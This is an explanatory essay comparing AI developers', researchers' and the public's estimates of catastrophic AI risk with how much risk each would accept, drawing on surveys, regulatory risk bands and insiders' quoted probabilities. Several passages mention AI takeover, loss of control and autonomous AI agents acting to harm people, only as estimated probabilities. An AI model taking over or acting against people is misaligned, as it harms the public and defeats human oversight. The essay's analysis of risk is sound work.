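# How much AI risk developers and the public will accept, and who should set the limit

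## Risk estimates, risk tolerance and deployment thresholds

Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a person or an institution will accept, given what they gain by taking it. In artificial intelligence, frontier companies are the first to judge how much risk is too much. These are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models and decide when to release them. Some of their leaders think the technology could end in disaster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI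 could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic also warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

AI companies continue to build, but the public appears to want far stricter safety standards. Most people surveyed in Australia, for instance, would hold AI to standards like those of commercial aviation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

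These figures do not establish whether developers accept a danger that the public refuses, because Amodei and Hubinger were estimating the risk, while the Australians were saying what safety standard they wanted.

### Estimate, tolerance, worry and trust

A risk estimate is how likely and how severe someone thinks a harm is. Risk tolerance is the most risk they will accept, and you can infer little about it from their estimate.

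Suppose Maria and Tom both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, and both expect AI to cure several major diseases. Maria would accept a risk of up to 10% for the cures, and Tom no more than one in 10,000. Maria wants the next model released and Tom wants it stopped, even though they agree on the risk and the benefits. Now suppose both would accept a risk of up to 1%, but Maria puts the actual risk at 0.1% and Tom at 10%. They would take the same sides as before, so a poll that asked only whether to release the model would get the same answers in both cases.

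Disagreements about estimates and tolerances need different remedies, though. If Maria and Tom differ in their estimates of the risk, tests of the model or a record of accidents might bring them closer to agreement. Such evidence doesn't settle a disagreement about how much risk to accept, so somebody has to decide whose limit counts. Tolerance can still depend on facts as well as values. If Tom had doubted the cures, evidence that they work might have raised his limit. The tolerance gap is the difference between the developers' tolerance and the public's, and it excludes any difference in their estimates.

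People's worry about a risk may not match their estimate of it or their tolerance for it. A nervous flyer may know the odds of a crash, dread the flight and board anyway. In each year from 2023 to 2025, about half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, a finding that Axios reported alongside Amodei's 25%. The Pew finding contains no probability and no limit, so it cannot show how much risk those Americans would accept.

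Whether people accept an AI risk can depend on whether they trust those who manage it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews survey research, mainly from North America and Europe, and finds low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. Trust in governments is often not high either. Someone may believe that a carefully run AI programme would be safe enough but oppose the one on offer because they doubt the company will run it carefully. In a poll, that person looks the same as someone with a very low risk tolerance. Dreksler and colleagues also note that people's thoughts about something differ from their feelings about it, and that neither translates directly into behaviour. Most of the survey questions in the database they used, which covers 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, concern knowledge and beliefs.

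Insiders' statements also mix risk estimates with risk tolerance. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated that there is "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He then compared this estimate with a tolerance, writing that the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk "to an acceptable level". He gave no number for either, so readers learn only that his limit is below the present risk.

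He joined anyway, because he thought OpenAI "could significantly reduce risk" if it rose to the occasion. His choice shows why conduct is an unreliable guide to risk tolerance. Economists distinguish a stated preference, what people say they would accept when asked, from a revealed preference, what they appear to accept judging by what they do. If an executive gives 25% odds of disaster and keeps building, this shows that they find 25% acceptable only if stopping would remove that risk. An executive who expects rivals to build the same systems anyway may think that their own company adds little to the danger, or even reduces it. Their conduct then shows a tolerance for marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. It doesn't show whether their belief about rivals is right or merely convenient.

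### Risk, capability and deployment thresholds

A risk tolerance has no effect on a release until somebody turns it into a rule. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and a severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold could be that the likelihood of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a limit stated as something a model can do, such as giving usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, the developer must put specified safeguards in place before going further.

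A deployment threshold is any limit, of either kind, that decides whether a system may be released. Limits on computing power usually do not qualify. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, training a model with more than 10^25 operations places extra duties on its developer but does not by itself block release. Koessler and colleagues argue that computing power is too poor a proxy for danger to decide whether a system is released and should serve only as a first filter.

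Frontier companies mostly use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A developer can test whether a model gives competent advice on culturing a pathogen. To estimate the probability that someone then kills a thousand people with the pathogen, the developer would also need to know how many people would try, how many of them could get access to the model, what else they would need and how well society would defend itself. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies first set a risk threshold, then model the paths to harm to work out which capabilities would breach it, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds when making decisions.

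If a company skips the first step, its capability threshold does not show how much risk it tolerates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors that affect its probability, such as who the likely attackers are. Two companies could adopt the same biological-weapons threshold while one accepts a hundred times as much risk as the other, because it serves more anonymous users or has weaker safeguards. The terminology can also be confusing. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used "risk thresholds" for limits that Koessler and colleagues class as capability thresholds, because they contained no probability of harm.

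Developers accept some level of risk every time they release a system, whether or not anyone has written that level down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that deploys a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon.

### Three bands instead of one line

Safety regulators outside AI seldom treat risks as simply acceptable or unacceptable. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses two limits to divide risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) is the standard text on this scheme. HSE is moving the scheme to its website and does not intend to change the principles.

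A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and the activity may not go ahead in its current form, whatever its benefits. A risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable and needs no further safety measures. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, the limits for the death of a member of the public are one in 10,000 and one in a million per plant-year.

In the band between them, the operator may proceed only after reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test deliberately favours safety, since an operator can refuse a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a safeguard that costs £1 million and prevents £800,000 of harm, but under ALARP the operator would normally have to install it because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit. Koessler and colleagues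 note that critics have called the rule vague and said it encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation.

Applying the scheme to AI shows that the question "how much risk would you accept?" is ambiguous. Someone who answers 1% may mean that any higher risk is unacceptable, without meaning that a developer at 0.9% has done enough. Under ALARP, a company well inside the upper limit still fails if it left out a cheap safeguard, so compliance depends on effort as well as the level of risk. The scheme also doesn't strictly need numbers. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the three categories as applying across the whole spectrum of risks, "whether or not they are quantifiable". That suits AI, where risk estimates are poor, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever sorts the risks into categories.

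Regulators also relate the limit to the size of the disaster. The F/N diagram, a common chart for this, shows a number of deaths on the horizontal axis and how often accidents kill at least that many people on the vertical axis. The boundary of the intolerable region usually slopes downward, so an accident that could kill a thousand people has to be much rarer than one that could kill ten. These charts were not designed with human extinction in mind.

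### Whose estimates and whose tolerance

Four groups supply the evidence on AI risk, and they stand in different relations to the decision.

The staff and leaders of frontier companies build the systems, and the leaders decide on releases. AI researchers in general are a much larger group, spread across universities and all kinds of companies, and most have no say in whether a frontier model is released. Risk and policy experts, such as Koessler and Ziosi, study hazards and regulation. The public shares in the benefits and harms but has seldom had a direct say. Its views also vary by country. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain, though most of the surveys they reviewed come from North America and Europe.

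The word "experts" can cover any of the first three groups, so it should not stand in for "developers". Experts also disagree enormously about the odds of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts them at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gives 10% to 20% and calls all such numbers wild guesses. An average of these estimates does not show what the executives of three or four companies believe, much less what risk they would accept.

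Views also differ among company staff. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, wrote that in general the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. If he is right, a survey of junior engineers would understate decision-makers' risk estimates. Selection probably also skews the risk tolerance of staff. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn about AI risk, and Axios quotes him as writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". When people who find the risk intolerable leave, or never apply, those who remain will tend to tolerate more risk than their profession as a whole.

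### Per flight, per year, per release, by 2100

Even a clear estimate from a known person means little unless we know which harm and what period it covers. Amodei gave no period for his 25%, and "really, really badly" could describe outcomes well short of extinction. Press accounts of Christiano's November 2026 lectures in Toronto contain at least three figures. Constantin (2026) reports one in the headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that within a year AI prevents people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or suffer collateral damage. The article also quotes "a coin flip" for a takeover if developers build AI as fast and as carelessly as they can. These figures are compatible because the 20% covers more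 kinds of harm than a takeover, and the coin flip applies only if developers are that fast and careless.

Periods can be converted, with care. If the probability of a catastrophe in any one year is p and stays constant, the probability of at least one over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

and, working backwards, p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). Take a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, or roughly 75 years. The yearly rate is 1 − 0.9^(1/75), which comes to 0.14%, or about one in 700. Now take 10% as the yearly rate. The chance of getting through 75 such years is 0.9^75, about one in 2,700, so catastrophe would be all but certain. Two people who both say "ten percent" can be some seventy times apart.

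Converting limits expressed in other units requires more information. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year exactly at that limit would suffer one such failure every twenty years on average, and each would destroy a single aircraft. Similarly, the yearly risk under a limit per model release depends on the number of releases. If the industry released twenty frontier models a year, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the risk would be about 2% a year and 78% over 75 years. A limit on marginal risk also depends on the baseline. Some developers compare a new model with their own previous one and others with a competitor's, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let the total risk rise without anyone detecting it.

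A constant yearly rate does not fit AI risk. A reactor that has run safely for ten years faces much the same danger in the eleventh, but Christiano fears a particular period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster than anyone can control them. He thinks that period could begin within months or take several years. If he is right, a 10% risk by 2100 might fall almost entirely within a few years, and a yearly rate of 0.14% would badly understate the danger in those years and overstate it in most of the others. A company deciding on a release needs to know which years those are, and an estimate "by 2100" does not include that information.

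## How much catastrophic AI risk the public says it would accept

Pollsters seldom ask people how large a risk of AI catastrophe they would accept. More often, they ask how likely a catastrophe is or how much it worries people. The most direct attempt to measure acceptable risk is the 2025 round of the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), in which University of Queensland researchers asked 933 Australians about safety standards, delays and trade-offs.

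### The Australian survey

The psychologist Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of survey respondents expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support a 50-year delay. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Noetel does not define catastrophe in the article, though he names biological weapons and nuclear strikes among the dangers that forecasters fear. The survey's technical report dates from 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

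In a random sample of 933 people, the margin of error is about three percentage points for an answer near 50%. The 94% and the 80% are clear majorities, but "half" could be a small majority or a small minority. Recruitment may be a larger source of error. For the 2024 round, the researchers recruited 1,141 adults through an online panel, set quotas for gender, age group and state, and weighted the answers to match the census. This corrects for a panel with too few young people, but not for one whose members think about technology differently from the general public. Noetel does not give the 2025 weighting method, the exact questions or the answer options.

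The missing wording matters most for the 94%. "Aviation safety standards" could mean aviation's accident rate or the government oversight of flying, in which regulators certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes. Someone who wants that kind of oversight for AI has not named a probability. Other answers suggest that many respondents had oversight in mind. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and nine in ten said measures such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust. Asked to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much.

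The delay question comes closer to measuring what people would give up for lower risk. People who backed the ten-year delay would give up a decade of whatever advanced AI might bring to reduce the risk by 4.5 percentage points. But they might not accept the remaining 0.5%. Someone who never wants advanced AI would also back the delay, as would someone who expects little from it and sees no harm in waiting. Support for a 50-year delay is especially hard to interpret because many older respondents would not live to see it end. They may have been thinking of their grandchildren, or they may not have believed in the benefits.

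### Where "4,000 times riskier than flying" comes from

Noetel compares the aviation answer with expert estimates of AI risk. He puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at one in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. He writes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher according to expert forecasters and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. He likens the lower figure to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

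Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year. Five crashes a day make 1,825 a year, so each aircraft would have to carry about 330 people, which is realistic for a large Dreamliner. AI is not killing 600,000 people a year, of course. The figure is an expected value, which spreads a possible future disaster evenly over the years in which it might happen:

expected deaths per year = P × D / T

Here P is the probability of the catastrophe, D is the number of people it would kill and T is the period in years. Noetel reports that forecasters put P between 2% and 12% by 2100, so T is about 75. He doesn't state D, but with P at 2%, it must be 600,000 × 75 / 0.02, or 2.25 billion people, somewhat more than a quarter of humanity.

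That is an odd number to assume, and it does not fit his other figure, because with the same death toll a 12% probability gives 24,000 times the risk of flying, not 30,000. A mixture of outcomes fits better. Suppose the 2% consists of a 0.4% chance of extinction, with 8 billion deaths, and a 1.6% chance of a disaster that kills one person in ten. The expected toll is then 32 million plus 12.8 million deaths, or just under 600,000 a year, which is almost exactly 4,000 times aviation's. If the 12% consists of a 3% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of the smaller disaster, the multiple is about 28,000. Noetel may have used other inputs. But if he did something like this, extinction makes up only a fifth of the probability behind his lower figure but seven tenths of the expected deaths.

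Other published estimates give very different multiples. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It also lists LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01%. In a more recent study from Noetel's university, experts saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce the risk. However, that study counted either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as a catastrophe, according to UQ News (2026).

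| Assumption | Probability | Deaths | Years | Expected deaths per year | Multiple of aviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single death toll that gives Noetel's lower figure | 2% | 2.25 billion | 75 | 600,000 | 4,000 |
| Same probability, everyone dies | 2% | 8 billion | 75 | 2.1 million | 14,000 |
| Same probability, one person in ten dies | 2% | 800 million | 75 | 213,000 | 1,400 |
| Top of the forecasters' range, one in ten dies | 12% | 800 million | 75 | 1.3 million | 8,500 |
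| Metaculus estimate for AI, everyone dies | 3% | 8 billion | 75 | 3.2 million | 21,000 |
| LeCun's upper limit, everyone dies | 0.01% | 8 billion | 75 | 11,000 | 70 |
| Queensland experts, smallest toll that counts | 10% | 1 million | 5 | 20,000 | 130 |

The last row has a high probability and a short period, but its multiple is about a thirtieth of Noetel's because the assumed disaster is much smaller. This row is also the least certain, because a million deaths is a minimum, so the expected toll could be far higher, but the 10% may include financial disasters that kill nobody.

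Noetel's multiple also depends on the choice of aviation figure. It compares worldwide totals, but only some people fly. Spread over 8 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year from AI is a yearly risk of about one in 13,000 per person. Someone who takes two flights a year has a one in 15 million chance of dying from flying that year. AI would be about 1,100 times as dangerous as flying for that person, and about 45 times as dangerous for someone who takes 50 flights a year.

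Noetel's claim that AI falls well short of aviation's safety record holds under nearly any of these assumptions, but the precise multiple does not hold up. The multiple also doesn't measure the tolerance gap, because it includes no figure for the risk that developers would accept.

### Aviation-level safety and a 1% gamble

The same arithmetic can turn the aviation benchmark into a limit. If AI may cause no more than 150 expected deaths a year, the highest acceptable probability of extinction by 2100 is 150 × 75 / 8 billion, or about one in 700,000. The 0.5% risk in the delay question is about 3,600 times this limit, and a 1% risk is about 7,000 times the limit.

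Yet only half of the Australians refused the 1% risk. Some of the other half may have been unsure, but if all of them would have taken the risk, at least 44% of the sample both demanded aviation-level safety and accepted a risk thousands of times greater.

These people's answers may be consistent. In Noetel's account, the aviation standard offers no benefit, while the 1% risk comes with a stable climate and 20 more years of life. For a woman who expects to live another 40 years, a 1% risk of a catastrophe certain to kill her would reduce her life expectancy by 0.4 years, and she would gain 20 years in return. If people cared only about their own life expectancy, almost everyone should have accepted the 1% risk.

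Some respondents who refused the offer may have been thinking of people not yet born, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. Others may object to gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. Or they may not have believed the offer. Someone who is sure that AI will never solve climate change would see only a 1% risk of disaster with no benefit. *The Economics of p(doom)* avoids this last problem by modeling a "benevolent social planner" instead of surveying the public. It examines what probability of extinction the planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth, and the planner's beliefs are set by assumption. In a survey, a single yes-or-no answer does not reveal whether the respondent doubted the offer.

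The aviation benchmark has a different weakness, which is that it leads respondents towards agreeing. Nearly everyone knows that flying is very safe, but few could say how safe, and it is easy to agree that AI should be at least as safe. Someone who would accept a risk of one in 1,000 might agree without realising how strict the standard is, and so give the same answer as someone who would accept one in 700,000.

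Using driving as the benchmark could have produced a very different headline. Road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so by Noetel's figure of 600,000 expected deaths, AI is about half as dangerous as road traffic. If most Australians also agreed that AI should be at least as safe as driving, a columnist could report that AI already meets public expectations. Researchers could test whether people would agree to either benchmark by randomly assigning half the sample to each. If large majorities of both halves said yes, we would learn little about how much risk people will accept.

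The benchmark also averages over outcomes that people may not regard as equal. Aviation kills some passengers in most years, while a 2% risk of AI catastrophe would by far most likely lead to no such disaster, but could lead to billions of deaths at once. If the public, like many safety regulators, wants larger accidents to be disproportionately rarer, it would accept only an extinction risk below one in 700,000.

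### Small probabilities on survey scales

A limit of one in 700,000 is far smaller than the probabilities people use in daily life, and many questionnaires can't record a number that small. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents gave the likelihood that AI leads to human extinction "in the next decade or two" on a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of one percentage point up to 100%. Anyone who thought the chance was one in 1,000 had to leave the slider at zero or move it to 1% and overstate their view tenfold. If researchers used the same slider to ask for a maximum acceptable risk, the strictest answer above zero would be 1%, which is 7,000 times the aviation limit.

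That questionnaire does allow an indirect estimate of tolerance, because respondents also chose whether society should accelerate AI progress, maintain the current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% and wants to maintain the current rate apparently accepts a 3% risk for the benefits they expect. Someone who gives the same estimate but wants to slow down probably has a lower limit, unless they think slowing down has no downside or does nothing for safety. Pairs of answers like these could put rough bounds on many people's tolerance without asking anyone to name a tiny number.

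The bounds would be only as reliable as the estimates behind them, and those can change within an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Audience members estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. They answered before the event and again after a 13-minute talk, a longer moderated conversation and some questions. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

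People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. But if an hour of discussion can move newcomers' estimates this much, a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal a settled view on whether 1% is too high.

The answer options can matter as much as the arguments. The lowest band that Kestin and Soares offered was "under 5%", labeled "very unlikely or impossible", which grouped a one-in-30 chance with a one-in-a-billion chance. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 could enter any number, and their median answer was 5%. Kestin and Soares's lowest band would have hidden the differences among many of those answers.

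Some pollsters ask whether an outcome is likely instead of asking for a number, but these answers are also hard to interpret. When YouGov polled Americans in 2023, 18% said the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade, yet it is hard to believe that so many people lived as though they expected this. In another YouGov poll, from October 2025, most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity, while 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, as Android Central reported. It seems more likely that some respondents agreed with whichever statement they were shown than that they all held both beliefs, although the two are compatible because a machine could kill people without being more intelligent than them.

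The share of people who appear to fear extinction depends heavily on the question. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that one in four Australians believed AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years", up from one in five in 2023. Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and estimated that only 4% of the population would choose AI, against 42% for nuclear war. A person could believe that AI presents a risk of extinction, however small, and still think nuclear war is the most likely cause.

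### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Headlines gave the combined figure of 73%. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, infers that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That inference is fair, but the answers don't show how large people think the risk is, and respondents didn't have to say how much risk they would accept.

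Quinnipiac came closest to asking about risk tolerance with a question on requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Support was 86%, with 9% opposed. Like the Australian delay question, this one mentions a downside but leaves out how much slower development would be and how much safer AI would become. Another question offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Which group is stricter depends on what the evaluation would have to show. Someone who would let development restart if the risk were found to be less than 5% is more tolerant than someone who chose slowing down but could never accept a 1% risk.

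AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% chose "too fast", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% chose "too slow". The remaining quarter or so thought the pace was about right.

People can want AI to slow down for reasons other than catastrophe. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He could answer "too fast" even if he saw no risk of extinction.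 In Australia, almost two-thirds also think AI is moving too fast, and the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) lists their top concerns as jobs, privacy and criminal misuse.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on 18 September that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that the public wants to slow AI development but not stop it. None of these polls measured whether people would accept one kind of danger more readily than the other. If they would, a single figure for "catastrophic risk" would hide the difference.

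The American polls have an advantage over many others because they select people at random. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and AP-NORC recruits its panel randomly. Roser left panels that anyone can join out of his comparison because they can be badly misleading. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% agreed when the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. He also found that many people who would otherwise pick a side choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 37% chose the middle answer, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys he compared still had more negative answers than positive ones, so question wording does not explain the direction of American opinion.

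Public opinion of AI also seems to have worsened. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, while 31% expected more harm than good. By September 2026, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend. To find out whether tolerance for risk has fallen, pollsters would have to ask about the same risk and benefits over several years, as the Queensland researchers could do with their 1% gamble.

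Many voters also do not act as though AI has exceeded the risk they would accept. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely and still ranked AI below other concerns. They may have given up on politicians, or they may mean something weaker by "likely" than a forecaster would. A few may think extinction is so distant that rent and health care come first.

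## How much catastrophic risk AI researchers and company leaders accept

AI researchers have answered far more questions about how likely a catastrophe is than about what probability of catastrophe should stop development. Company leaders have given estimates in interviews, but they have hardly ever said how much risk they would accept. Their tolerance has to be inferred from a few remarks and from their decision to keep building AI.

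### Estimates from AI researchers

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey conducted in the autumn of 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Nearly all of them estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most also answered one of three narrower questions about extinction, assigned at random.

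| Outcome | Period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly, for example through human extinction | Long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not stated | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
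| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the general question about extinction was 5%, but a minority gave figures high enough to raise the mean to 16.2%, so either number is a fair summary. Wording also affected the answers. The median for extinction caused by losing control of AI was twice as high, even though that is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Grace and colleagues warn about such effects, citing an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the form of the question.

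Only 15% of the people contacted for the survey took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined because many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in AI doom, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many other sceptics declined for the same reason, the figures are too high.

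The newer Queensland study of experts covers a shorter period and a much wider range of harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Harms counted as catastrophic if they caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

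For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Its highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, the estimates for those two risks fell to 12%, three other risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure, and it would be a mistake to calculate one by treating the 18 risks as independent. They expect the risks to be correlated, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen independent 10% risks would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but if the same few disasters accounted for every category, the combined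 risk would be little more than 21.5%.

The definition explains much of the difference from other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues point out that in forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths, the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Recruitment may also explain some of the difference, because people tend to specialise in dangers they take seriously. Experts could nominate themselves, and each rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some of them.

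The panel did not say how much risk it would accept. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", but that is their own comparison with rules from other fields. A panellist who estimated the risk at 20% might still think the benefits justify it.

### Estimates from company leaders

In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (The Texas Orator, *Our Final Invention?*, 2024). The statement listed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war but gave no estimate of its probability and no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

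Some industry figures have been more specific. The website of the book that Soares co-wrote collects dated quotations under the title *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. The oldest is from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who was asked in 2011 how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the first year after AI reached roughly human level, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In 2023 Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment work and now at Anthropic, agreed with an interviewer whose own estimate was between 10% and 90%. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said 50% in 2024, for an "undefined time period".

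Christiano's 2023 estimates, made before he joined OpenAI's board, depended heavily on how catastrophe was defined. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in some way by then.

The list includes only people who signed the 2023 extinction statement, so it leaves out leaders who think the danger is negligible. The book also criticizes single probabilities of doom, because a person who gives a high number may think that the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, or that it could but won't. Only the second kind of estimate would fall sharply if governments acted.

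### The few stated limits

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who took a two-year position at OpenAI to work on safety, is one of the few insiders to name a limit. His February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?* defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

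Aaronson's reason was mainly curiosity. He hoped that a later model might prove deep theorems, find the true quantum theory of gravity or explain consciousness. He might have accepted a 2% risk for that knowledge, twice the risk that half of the Australians in the Queensland survey refused for more practical rewards. His limit is about 14,000 times the one in 700,000 that follows from the aviation benchmark. But he is one scientist answering a question he made up, about a reward that appeals to scientists more than to most people.

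Some readers mistook the 2% for his estimate of the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, posted the following month, he pointed out that he had never given an estimate, and then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2%. That was about the limit he had set, but he thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

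This means his position does not necessarily show that he tolerates extra risk. If AI prevents as many catastrophes as it causes, building it does not raise the total risk, and even someone who would accept no extra risk could support it. The Faust parameter matters only if AI raises the total risk.

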